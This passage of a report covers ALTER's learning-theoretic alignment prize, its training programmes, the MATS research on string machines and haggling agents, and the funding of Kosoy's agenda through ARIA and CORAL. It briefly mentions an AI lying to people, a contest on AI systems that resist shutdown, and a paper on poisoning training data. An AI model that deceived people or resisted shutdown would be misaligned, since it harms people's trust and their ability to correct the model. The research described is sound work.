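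ALTER's other suggestion was to study how hard planning is to compute for agents with a fixed, finite memory. When there are traps, finding even an approximately best plan for a Bayesian agent is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is true even with a small number of hypotheses and no chance events. The result applies when the agent may use any policy, and the problem might be easier when memory is limited. Kosoy later added the question of how close to the best plan an efficient algorithm could get.

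Traps are especially hard to avoid around other agents, because those agents remember what the AI has done. A person who catches an AI lying may never trust it again, and the AI cannot go back and try honesty instead.

### How the list had changed

Five months earlier, Kosoy had named ten problems in *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. Six of them reappeared in the prize announcement, where she split the problem on intelligence and value learning into two topics. The conjectures about superrationality were new.

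Kosoy dropped four problems. One was learning with "imperceptible" rewards, which depend on things the agent cannot observe. Another was quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the one that looks best. The third was antitraining, which would keep an AI from learning about particular subjects while it learned about others. The fourth was the overlap between algorithmic information theory and statistical learning theory. Kosoy did not explain the cuts, and they need not mean she had lost interest. She gave two theorems on imperceptible rewards as examples of work good enough to win, and in April 2023 she included the subject in her research plans again, under the name "hidden rewards".

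### What an entry had to contain

To win, an entrant had to produce either a new theorem that was relevant to a topic and difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. ALTER gave four examples of existing work that would have been substantial enough when it was new, all from Kosoy's and Appel's own research. Two of these were the main definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism, with the theorems about it, and the corresponding definition in basic inframeasure theory, the mathematics underlying infra-Bayesianism.

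Entries could be posts on LessWrong or papers on a preprint server. When a reader asked, ALTER confirmed that entrants could also publish their work in academic venues. Teams could enter and would share the money. ALTER excluded its board, the judges, the judges' close relatives and partners, and anyone it employed or supported. This was sensible, but it ruled out Kosoy, Appel and Weinstein, who were among the few people already working on the agenda.

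Kosoy would choose three finalists herself, then judge them with Appel, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, and Daniel Filan, who had interviewed her for AXRP. Each judge would give a score from 0 to 4, and the entry with the highest total would win if it had at least 12 of the possible 16 points, an average of 3 per judge. An entry with a 4 from three judges would reach 12 even if the fourth gave it a 0, so no judge could veto an entry that the others thought excellent. Any two judges, including Kosoy and Appel, could block an entry by giving it fewer than 4 points between them.

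If no finalist reached 12, ALTER would keep the money. It offered no smaller prizes for promising but incomplete work.

### The prize as a route to a job

Kosoy wrote that hiring was her "foremost reason" for organising the prize. A winner who wanted a research post at ALTER would be on a "fast track" to one, but not guaranteed it. ALTER would consider at least one member of a winning team, and quite likely all of them if it could afford to. The 50,000 dollars was less than the lowest annual salary for the 2022 post, so the job could easily have been worth more than the money to a mathematician who wanted to do this work full-time.

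A contest is a better test of research ability than an interview, because the organiser sees the research before making an offer. Kosoy also wanted to find people who needed little supervision. She promised entrants no mentoring and called this one of the advantages of the process. She did expect to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a Discord server that serious contestants could ask to join.

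Before the contest deadline, the collapse of FTX had left ALTER's funding for researchers in doubt. By June 2023, Kosoy had also decided to give future hires more guidance rather than rely on their independence. The contest still tested for that independence and continued under its original terms for almost four more months.

### One submission

The prize attracted one submission, which ALTER said was not good enough to win. Nobody received the money or a job through the fast track.

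Other prizes in the field did much better. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. The ELK prize was for proposals on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. LessWrong lists the number of entries and winners for both. It says the AI Alignment Prize paid 50,000 dollars in total, although its figures for the four rounds add up to 60,000.

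| Contest | Entries | Winners | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 | $274,000 |
| ALTER's prize | 1 | 0 | $0 |

Prize money cannot explain the difference, since ALTER's single prize was worth more than any whole round of the AI Alignment Prize. But ALTER required very different work from entrants than the earlier contests, which accepted essays and informal proposals. Kosoy has said that without the AI Alignment Prize, she would probably have written her 2018 account of the agenda much later or not at all, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. Because that essay lacked such theorems, it could hardly have won the prize she later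 designed.

The required background put off at least one reader, who was excited by the announcement but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. The background was also harder to learn during the contest than soon afterwards. Kosoy's overview appeared in April 2023, less than six months before the deadline. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, a self-study guide that includes technical papers on reinforcement learning, appeared in November, five weeks after the deadline. Entrants to the ELK contest, by contrast, had a long report that explained the contest's one problem from the beginning.

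Difficulty may not be the only reason, because entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell by three quarters even though it accepted essays and never required a theorem. Its organisers thought that it lacked prestige and that running it took too much of their time. One entrant suspected that about thirty people had tried alignment research for the first time in the early rounds, then given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. If so, a contest that used the founders' own theorems as its standard would probably discourage more beginners than one open to essays.

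All these contests paid only for success, but failure in ALTER's meant much more unpaid work. In each of the other two, about one entry in six won something. Their entrants could also write an essay in weeks, whereas proving a new theorem in an unfamiliar theory might take half a year, with no partial reward. At the lowest salary ALTER had advertised, half a year's work was worth 30,000 dollars. Someone who could earn that elsewhere would have needed a 60% chance of winning for the prize money alone to make up for it. The chance of a job made entering more worthwhile, but only for those who wanted one and expected to win.

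Poor publicity is a less convincing explanation. ALTER advertised the prize mainly to people who already followed alignment research, and many mathematicians who could have done the work probably never heard about it. But ALTER had quickly filled the 2022 post through the same forums, and that post made similar demands on a mathematician. The main difference was that the post paid a salary from the first day. Time was not short either, since the contest stayed open for over a year, and one reader praised ALTER for giving so much notice.

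The decision not to offer mentoring is harder to assess. Entrants could get comments on proposals and answers to questions, which may be as much help as most contests offer. But the lack of mentoring probably mattered more here, because so few people understood the theory well enough to check whether a research idea made sense.

While ALTER's prize was open, AI Alignment Awards ran two contests on principles almost opposite to ALTER's. One was about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and the other was about systems that resist being switched off. The contests were aimed mainly at newcomers, and entries were limited to 500 words. Most prizes were to be between 1,000 and 20,000 dollars, with up to 100,000 for exceptional work.

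A researcher who had worked on the shutdown problem criticized this design, saying that it was strange to expect meaningful progress from 500-word essays and that calling this a research contest might offend actual researchers. Another commenter complained that the four judges together had hardly any first-author papers at the leading machine learning conferences, and that established academics would take this as a bad sign. ALTER's panel had no senior academic, so it could have faced the same complaint. Some mathematicians who did hear of ALTER's prize may have doubted that winning it would help their careers, although they could still publish the same theorem in a journal.

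With only one contest and one entry, nobody can confidently separate these causes. The comparison with the 2022 post is the strongest evidence, and it suggests that ALTER would have done better to pay people while they learned the theory. Still, ALTER lost little, since it kept its 50,000 dollars and the contest mainly took some of Kosoy's time.

### A prize for AI safety research in Israel

In 2025 ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) set up a different prize, an annual award for research done in Israel on any aspect of AI safety. According to IAAI, ALTER sponsored the 2025 prize, which went to Yonatan Slutzky, Yotam Alexander, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen for *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*. They studied a type of neural network that training usually steers towards solutions that also work on new data. They proved that adding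 certain examples to the training data can destroy this tendency, even though every example is correctly labelled.

Two other papers received honourable mentions. One, by Ofir Cohen and colleagues, assesses how well language models understand information security. The other, by Rom Himelstein, Amit Levi and their co-authors, is about tests of social bias. Many such tests treat a model as fair if it declines to answer a loaded question, according to Technion's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi* (2026). The researchers got models to answer instead and found substantial stereotypes that the usual tests had missed.

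The winning paper contains difficult mathematics about learning, the kind ALTER had hoped to attract in 2022, but it does not belong to Kosoy's agenda. It had already been accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the bias paper appeared at AAAI, another major one. Researchers risk almost nothing by entering because they can submit work they have done anyway, but for the same reason the prize may not lead to much additional research. ALTER hopes that it will create an incentive for safety research in Israel and make the work more visible there and abroad. Nominations for the 2026 prize close on 30 December.

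## Training newcomers through courses and mentoring

The prize had drawn a single entry, but at the end of 2023 ALTER reported that a new list of people interested in mathematical AI alignment had drawn "well over 100 responses". Filling in a form takes a few minutes, so the number is weak evidence of how many people could have done the research. ALTER placed the list among work done largely through the separate American project, and did not specify how the two had divided the task. The organisers had begun introducing people on the list to one another, but ALTER did not report the results.

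Earlier that year, ALTER (2023) said it was "helping support" a workshop on singular learning theory, but did not say whether the help was financial. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. It is a separate research programme from Kosoy's, so the workshop could at most have brought people into a neighbouring field.

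### Szucs's six-week course

In spring 2025, Gergely Szucs taught an online course in learning theory, with Alex Flint as co-organiser. This was the closest ALTER's side came to running its own training, since Szucs worked for the American sister project. ARIA, the British research agency, funded the participants' refunds.

The course grew out of a set of problems that Szucs had written for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024. He and his co-organiser decided to teach everything needed to solve them, from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism. This would take a long time, so they began with a six-week trial that covered only the early part. Each week had a one-hour video lecture, an hour of discussion and a problem set meant to take two hours, for a total of 24 hours over the trial.

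The organisers aimed the course at people who wanted to answer hard questions about:

- Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and versions in which the agent sees only part of the state
- bandit problems, in which an agent must find the best of several options by trying them
- learnability and sample complexity, or whether a learner can succeed at all and how much data it needs
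- PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning and the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a hypothesis class is

One example of the material is a standard theorem about PAC learning. Suppose that one of a million possible rules correctly classifies every example. If a learner picks any of these rules that fits 369 random examples, there is at least a 99% chance that it will misclassify at most 5% of new ones. The theorem depends on realizability, which here means that one of the possible rules is correct. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to remove this assumption, so students have to understand results like this one before the later theory makes much sense.

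Applicants needed the mathematical skill of a mathematics graduate, but not the degree. They had to submit solutions to two problems, one fairly straightforward and one hard, and partial answers were welcome. The course cost 200 dollars. Participants would get back 25 dollars for each week they attended and another 50 for finishing, so anyone who completed it would pay nothing.

The organisers said they had received "a very promising number of submissions". They do not seem to have published figures for admissions, attendance or completion, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refund kept participants attending.

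In *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, Kosoy (2025) posted the course's recordings, homework and lecture notes for people who want to work on the agenda but lack the background. There were no plans to run the course again, and Szucs had left by then.

Newcomers also have a better introduction to infra-Bayesianism than they had in 2022, when the advice was to read the original posts in order. Diffractor and Kosoy, who wrote those posts, now advise beginners not to start with them, because the notation is obsolete and teaching was not their main purpose. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which covers ordinary reinforcement learning first and then generalises the same concepts.

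### Kosoy's stream in MATS

The MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) programme pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Kosoy's stream was for people who already had most of the skills of a research mathematician. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, ideal candidates had proved difficult original theorems, turned vague ideas into rigorous mathematics and navigated the literature independently. They also knew the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis, and could write up research in a crisp academic style. Applicants had to solve mathematical problems during selection.

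These requirements were close to those for the 2022 post at ALTER. The main difference was that scholars then received a weekly one-hour group call with Kosoy, replies to written questions usually within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. Prize entrants had no promise of such mentoring. MATS also gave applicants a link to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, so they could read the case against the theory before committing.

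ALTER did not run this training, and there is no sign that ALTER paid for it. When MATS advertised the stream, Kosoy was still a research associate at MIRI. ALTER nevertheless included the scholars' results in its mid-2024 update and singled out two, one on string machines and one on haggling.

### String machines

Ali Cataltepe, a scholar in the fifth MATS cohort, worked on how to describe complicated environments compactly. Learning theorists often use finite automata as hypotheses about an environment. These are machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed number of internal states. Many of the theorists' algorithms slow down as the number of states grows, and that number can be enormous even when the environment is easy to describe.

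Suppose an automaton has to check that each of 20 letters appears an even number of times in a text. An automaton that checks one letter needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so 20 separate automata need 40 states in total. A single automaton that checks all 20 letters needs a state for every combination, which is 2²⁰, or more than a million.

*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) develops a way to build such systems from small parts, based on an earlier sketch on the Alignment Forum. The basic part is a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. Its primary input determines how its state changes, and it can also have auxiliary inputs, which it copies into its output without reading. One transducer's output can become another's input, and a component called the meta-vertex can run a machine that another part has just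 built. The full framework uses category theory and applies to more than text, but strings of letters are the simplest case.

The original framework had no natural limit on the size of the outputs. Cataltepe and Kosoy added one by assigning each piece of data a *degree*, a whole number that behaves much like the length of a string, and restricting how much degree a transducer can add at each step. They proved that in a fixed machine with finitely many states and no meta-vertex, the total amount the transducers read grows at most linearly with input size. If each transducer takes time proportional to what it reads, the running time also grows at most linearly.

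Adding transducers can still cause trouble. If each of 30 transducers in a row doubles what it receives, a single letter becomes a string of more than a billion. Cataltepe and Kosoy proved that growth stays polynomial in the number of transducers under three conditions:

- The amount that each new transducer adds grows at most polynomially.
- The factor by which any transducer multiplies its input has a fixed ceiling.
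- The number of transducers that multiply at all grows no faster than the logarithm of the total.

In a chain of 1,000 transducers where ten double their input and the rest pass it on unchanged, the string grows only 1,024-fold.

They also asked which sets of strings these machines can recognise. They conjectured that without the meta-vertex the machines recognise only what ordinary finite automata can, but they only sketched a proof. With the meta-vertex, the machines can recognise more sets, including the set of palindromes. No finite automaton can do this for words of every length, because it would have to store an arbitrarily long first half.

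To test "abba", a transducer reads the word and builds a chain of small checkers, one for each letter, with the most recent letter's checker at the front. The meta-vertex then runs the chain on the same word. Each checker removes the first remaining letter if it matches and otherwise signals failure. The checkers for "abba" remove every letter. With "abca", the first checker removes the "a", but the second signals failure because it checks for a "c" and the next letter is "b".

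The paper describes its results as elementary, and they concern only how machines run. They do not show how an agent could learn which machine describes its surroundings, and they leave out machines that use probabilities. But an agent that prefers simple hypotheses needs a way to measure simplicity, and one measure, the length of the shortest program, is not computable in general. A compact language with limits on running time could eventually provide a usable substitute. A grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supported the work, and the acknowledgements do not mention ALTER.

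### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Another MATS scholar studied how two learning agents might come to cooperate. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* expands a draft by Kosoy, who had the original idea. It is another attempt to solve the grain-of-truth problem, in which agents cannot fully model each other.

The proposed agent has a finite set of hypotheses about how the other player behaves. Each is a small machine with a list of the replies the other player might make in each state, without probabilities. One hypothesis allows any reply at all, so the agent always has at least one that experience has not refuted. The agent values a hypothesis at the reward it could secure in the worst case if the hypothesis were true. The *Infra-Bayesian haggling* algorithm then has five steps:

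1. Find the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Keep those that promise the highest reward.
3. Choose one at random, weighted by the agent's prior.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow the policy until something refutes the hypothesis, then start again.

An agent like this starts with high demands and lowers them only when events force it to. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, if only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Both agents start out hoping to exploit the other, so both defect and find that they were wrong. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses. If each demands an average of 2.5 per round, at least one will get less than it demands, because together they can earn at most 4 in a round. Once both demands have fallen to 2,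 mutual cooperation can satisfy them.

The agents still have to start cooperating at the same moment. The argument uses "password" hypotheses for this, under which the other player will cooperate once the agent has made a particular sequence of moves, as long as the agent cooperates too. The agents try passwords of different lengths. If both happen to finish one in the same round, both cooperate, which confirms each agent's hypothesis and leaves neither with a reason to stop.

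The firmest result concerns a single agent. If one of its hypotheses is true, then as it gives more weight to the future, its average reward approaches at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The true hypothesis always survives, so whichever hypothesis the agent is following promises at least as much. Each wrong hypothesis either delivers what it promises or gets refuted at a limited cost, and there are only finitely many of them. The proof bounds the shortfall by

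3(1 − γ)·H·N²·R

where γ is the discount factor (how much the agent values each round compared with the one before), H is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the largest difference between two rewards. With 100 hypotheses of up to ten states and rewards from 0 to 3, the agent must look about 900,000 rounds ahead before the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1. Actual play might do much better.

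The theorem also requires that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state. This excludes an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Kosoy had included traps of this kind among the prize topics.

It remains a conjecture that two such agents usually reach an efficient outcome, one where neither could do better without the other doing worse. Even two agents may fail to reach one if one agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other, because it may lower its demands too quickly and settle for a reward of 1 by always defecting.

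With three players, the process can go wrong. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. All three start by asking for 3, and if they lower their demands at the same pace, Alice and Bob stop at 2. The result is (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

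In a later review of the post, Kosoy called it potentially an important step but wrote that "the jury is still very much out". She considered the argument for convergence informal and not yet a rigorous conjecture. She also acknowledged that she could hardly be impartial about work based on her own ideas. Her judgement is fair. The post turned a private draft into something other researchers could test, with one useful theorem and examples of where the idea fails.

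### The programme that lost its funding

In February 2025, Kosoy tried to set up a mentoring programme solely for the agenda. *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* describes a plan to take two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, from the end of May to the end of August. They would receive a stipend, have weekly calls with Kosoy and attend a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. The best would become leading candidates for further grants or for research jobs she hoped to create.

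A typical participant would take one of Kosoy's existing ideas and explain it in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results. She compared the projects with those of her MATS scholars, and the haggling post fits this description well. Such work suits an agenda whose founder has more ideas than time to develop them, but it is less useful for finding people who can set their own research direction.

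Kosoy reported that interest in the programme was "modest" and asked what was putting people off. One reader had postponed deciding whether to apply until after Szucs's course, which was due to end about a week before the application deadline. Another wanted to see a list of projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added one. The programme then did not go ahead because it lacked funding, and Kosoy directed applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship.

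ALTER reported that by mid-2025 Kosoy was mentoring Matthias Mayer in a fellowship run by PIBBSS. ALTER employed Kosoy by then, so it may have contributed some of her working time, but it did not claim a larger role.

### What became of the trainees

Szucs is the only person known to have gone from one of these training programmes to a paid job on the agenda. He wrote a post on quantum logic for a MATS research sprint in February 2023, which is listed in *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. ALTER's American sister project hired him later that year. He already had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford, so he needed to learn the agenda rather than how to do research. MATS probably let Kosoy see his work before anyone offered him a job, which is what she had wanted the prize to do.

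There seems to be no public record of what Cataltepe or the haggling post's author did next, or of what Mayer produced at PIBBSS. The course organisers did not publish a list of participants, so nobody can trace them either. None of these trainees was on CORAL's staff when Kosoy sought money for a third researcher. ALTER mentioned her research team again in mid-2026 but did not name its members, so one of the trainees could have joined since.

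The lack of recruits is not good evidence that the training failed, because that appeal brought in no money to pay one.

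## Grants, contracts and the move to a separate organisation

CORAL's appeal to fund a third researcher raised nothing, but other funders had been paying for work on the agenda for years. They included a cryptocurrency philanthropy, a donor lottery, several grant programmes and the British government. The legal arrangements changed along with the funders. ALTER first employed a mathematician directly, then supported a project in the United States, and by mid-2025 Kosoy's team was a separate organisation.

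| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $320,000; ALTER later returned about two thirds | Salary for the first research post | ALTER |
| Promised by June 2023 | Donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures | No figure given | A new researcher | Probably the American project, through Ashgro |
| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | Learning theory and mathematical alignment | ALTER, which considered directing part to the American project |
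| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $23,000 | General expenses, then learning theory | ALTER |
| 2024 | ARIA | No figure given | Theory for the Safeguarded AI programme | Ashgro, with ALTER as subcontractor |
| Reported in mid-2026 | UK AI Security Institute and ARIA | No figure given | CORAL's research to about the end of 2027 | CORAL, with Kosoy's salary paid through ALTER |
| Reported in mid-2026 | Open Philanthropy | No figure given | CORAL's research to about the end of 2027 | CORAL, with Kosoy's salary paid through ALTER |
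| Various years | MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund | No figure given | Kosoy's research | Kosoy directly |

The known amounts cover only a small part of the work. They total about $424,000 for learning theory if all the FTX money that ALTER kept went to the research post. In the application for a third researcher, Kosoy wrote that the group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year alone.

### The FTX grant

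The EA Forum entry on ALTER lists one grant from the FTX Future Fund, for $320,000, but not its purpose. This is almost certainly the grant that was to pay the first mathematician, because ALTER referred to a single grant from FTX and said that Weinstein's funding came from an FTX grant. At the salaries in the 2022 advertisement, the money would have lasted from just under two years to just over five, not counting other employment costs.

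ALTER set the remaining money aside after FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022, partly because the money might have to go to the people FTX had defrauded. The grant also led ALTER's bank to bar it from receiving any money from international organisations. In January 2023 ALTER had still not managed to collect its other grants. It hoped to solve the problem within months, and thought that EA Israel, the country's effective altruism organisation, might lend it money until then. Even with those grants, it now expected its money to last until the end of 2023 instead of the end of 2024.

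A grant for one mathematician had therefore disrupted funding for all of ALTER's other work, including biosecurity. This is a risk of running a research programme within a charity that has other causes, though ALTER did not draw that conclusion.

ALTER had largely resolved the banking problem by June 2023, but the grant took longer. At the end of the year, ALTER reported a settlement with the FTX Debtors, the bankrupt companies that were recovering money for creditors. The settlement allowed ALTER to keep the roughly $107,000, about a third of the grant, that it had spent or committed before the bankruptcy and return the other $213,000 or so. Weinstein had accepted the job only five months before FTX failed, and five months at the top advertised salary would have cost $75,000, so the money ALTER kept probably included pay it had already promised for later months.

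### The donor lottery and the American project

The replacement money came from a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism projects. By June 2023, ALTER had been promised the money but did not say how much.

By December, a new project in the United States had taken over from ALTER in managing the money for an additional researcher. The project's fiscal sponsor was Ashgro. A fiscal sponsor signs contracts and employs people on a project's behalf, usually for a percentage of the project's income, and is legally responsible for how the project spends its money. Ashgro therefore gave the project most of the benefits of registering as a charity, without the delay and paperwork.

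ALTER called the project independent but said it was supporting the project's work. The project was to fund learning-theoretic research outside Israel and had already hired Szucs. ALTER mentioned "the earlier funding" for an additional researcher. This was likely the donor-lottery money, because ALTER had by then returned the unspent FTX money, but ALTER did not state that the lottery money was now with Ashgro.

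### The award of $339,900

In the same update, ALTER announced the agenda's largest known grant, of $339,900. It was nominally from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but only $23,000 came from SFF. The other $316,900 came from Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong.

SFF intended its grant first for ALTER's general expenses and second for learning theory, but it paid only the amount by which its grant exceeded Lightspeed's, which was for learning theory alone. As a result, 93% of the combined award was for learning theory, and ALTER could use only $23,000 for its general costs. In December 2023 ALTER could afford to keep its core operations going for another year, although it had not decided how to allocate the money, and it could pay for new work only in learning theory. David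 Manheim later wrote in *ALTER Israel* (2024) that the combined award had left the charity's core work without full funding for 2024.

ALTER also had not decided how to divide the award between projects. It was considering whether to recommend that Lightcone send part of the Lightspeed grant to the American project. ALTER did not report the outcome in its next updates, so it is unclear how much of the $316,900 paid for work in Israel and how much for Szucs and Appel.

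### What ARIA wanted from the theory

In May 2024 Manheim was "very excited" about a new funder of mathematical work, the British research agency ARIA. Later that year, Kosoy joined ALTER to work on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million.

Under the programme's original plan, people would write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of how the system must behave. An AI would then design a controller and produce a proof that, if the model is right, the controller meets the specification. A much simpler program could check the proof, so people would not have to rely on the AI's claim.

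Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", was one of 22 in the theoretical part of the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theorists were to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write models, specifications and proofs. The planned result was a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. ARIA also wanted new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty. It listed imprecise probability, the branch of mathematics that includes credal sets, among the expertise it had brought together.

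A small example shows why ARIA might want this. Suppose a water system has two pumps that fail independently, and engineers know only that each has a 1% to 3% chance of failing in a given year. With a single estimate of 2%, they would calculate a 0.04% chance that both fail. If the true figure for each pump is 3%, the chance is 0.09%, and a proof based on the 2% estimate would not apply to the real system. A proof that covers the whole range guarantees that the chance is at most 0.09%, wherever in the range the true figures lie. ARIA's theorists call this a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. The maximin rule uses a credal set in the same way.

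ARIA's aims still only partly matched Kosoy's agenda. ARIA wanted languages for describing systems to be verified, whereas Kosoy mainly wants to know what an agent can learn about a world it cannot fully describe. Hers is the only one of the 22 projects with "learning" in its title, and many of the others are about category theory or program verification.

### Who held the contract

ALTER explained at the end of 2024 that the contract for Kosoy's project was with Ashgro, although ARIA lists the project under ALTER's name. ALTER was a subcontractor that employed Kosoy and supplied a small amount of Manheim's time for management.

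This arrangement let each organisation employ people where it was based. It also meant that Kosoy, who directed the whole project, worked for the subcontractor.

ARIA supervised the work more closely than a typical charitable funder would, with a research review every quarter. But ALTER could spend its contract income, including the overheads it charged, on anything. Many grants to non-profits cannot pay for lobbying, and by mid-2025 ALTER's own grants, from Open Philanthropy and two SFF donors, were only for AI policy. ALTER had sought contracts partly because the income was more flexible, and it had used some of it to pay a lobbyist for the salt campaign.

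At the end of 2024, ALTER expected almost all its 2025 income to come from two contracts, one with ARIA and one with RAND. One of these was for research by Kosoy, whose agenda ALTER had initially raised money to support. ALTER did not know whether either contract would continue past October 2025.

### ALTER-US becomes CORAL

In May 2024 Manheim called the American project "ALTER-US, our sister-project". It is almost certainly the project that was later named CORAL. The donation site Every.org has listed it both as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* and as the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*. Both listings describe it in the same single sentence, as a fiscally sponsored project for researchers pursuing learning-theoretic alignment. Appel also worked for ALTER-US and is now one of the two people on CORAL's team.

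The first name must have confused donors, because the Israeli charity and the American project shared an acronym, although the letters stood for different words and the two were legally unconnected. A donation to the American ALTER would have supported only mathematics, while the Israeli one also worked on AI policy, biosecurity and salt.

The separation took about a year and a half. In December 2023 the American project was new and officially independent. In May 2024 Manheim wrote that the work was "being split off more fully", and in December 2024 ALTER again described the separation as under way. By July 2025 ALTER was calling the team a separate organisation that had received "new and additional support".

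CORAL is separate from ALTER, but its donation page still describes it as a fiscally sponsored project, so the change of name did not make it an independent charity. ALTER still pays Kosoy's salary and helps with administration, and Kosoy lists an ALTER e-mail address on her LessWrong profile.

### Why the work left ALTER

ALTER has not fully explained the separation. Manheim's stated reason in May 2024, that the work "is not part of ALTER", does little to explain it. The project's original purpose, to fund research outside Israel, suggests a possible reason, since an American sponsor could hire researchers in other countries without involving an Israeli charity.

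The banking problem after FTX's collapse may be another reason for the move. Money held by an American sponsor does not have to pass through an Israeli bank, and a problem with one grant would no longer block funding for ALTER's other causes. But ALTER reported that it had largely resolved the banking problem six months before it announced the American project, and it never connected the two.

Funders' preferences may also have mattered, though the best evidence for this comes from after the separation began. In 2024 ALTER applied to SFF for its own funding. It received a small "speculation grant" but nothing in the main round, which had more good applications than SFF could fund. One of the people deciding on grants commented that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate. Another said that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER called the first comment unfortunate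 and thought the second reflected a slight misunderstanding, because its policy work was almost entirely international.

These comments were about ALTER, not Kosoy's research, and they came too late to have prompted the split. But they suggest why both organisations might welcome it. A funder who understands learning theory can judge CORAL without forming a view on biosecurity, and one who cares about AI standards can fund ALTER without assessing infra-Bayesianism. By mid-2025 the two also had different funding, and ALTER could not have used its AI policy grants to pay mathematicians even if it had wanted to keep employing them.

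Because of the split, newcomers to the agenda could no longer learn much about it from ALTER's updates. At the end of 2025, ALTER wrote only one line about Kosoy's research and referred readers to CORAL for details.

### Changes in Safeguarded AI

ARIA has changed the Safeguarded AI programme considerably since Kosoy's project began. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, chosen by competition, to develop the AI that would design controllers and write proofs. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that commercial AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

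ARIA decided to put more effort into the mathematical tools instead. It had designed them for computer-controlled physical systems, but now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to ARIA, the original demonstrations were based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which had turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, has since replaced Dalrymple as director.

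None of these decisions was aimed at CORAL. Kosoy's project belonged to the part of the programme that ARIA chose to expand, and when Ammann took over, ARIA promised that contracts, funding and objectives in that part would not change. But ARIA now marks seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's, and the other 15 as active.

ARIA does not explain the label, but the contract most likely just expired. In December 2024, ALTER was already unsure whether the income would last beyond October 2025, a month before ARIA announced its change of direction. ARIA also kept most of the theory projects going, so the closure does not look like a decision to abandon theory.

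The new direction could matter more if CORAL asks ARIA for another contract. In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to test such components by attacking them. A firewall with a proof of correctness would clearly be a success for the programme as it now stands, but it is less clear what a general theory of learning agents could contribute to the programme in the next few years.

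### Funding to the end of 2027

In mid-2026 ALTER reported that CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027 from "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government. The money covers Kosoy's salary and her research team, but ALTER did not give the amounts or explain how AISI and ARIA had divided their share.

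ARIA's part is puzzling if Kosoy's contract has closed. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025 with ARIA among its backers, may explain this. AISI announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and it named learning theory as one of the fields. The fund had £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

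If CORAL's money came from this fund, those figures would give a rough idea of how much it received. But the connection is a guess, because ALTER did not mention the fund and the three projects that AISI described in detail belong to other researchers. The fund had only just opened in July 2025, so it cannot be the source of the "new and additional support" that ALTER reported that month. Open Philanthropy is a more likely source.

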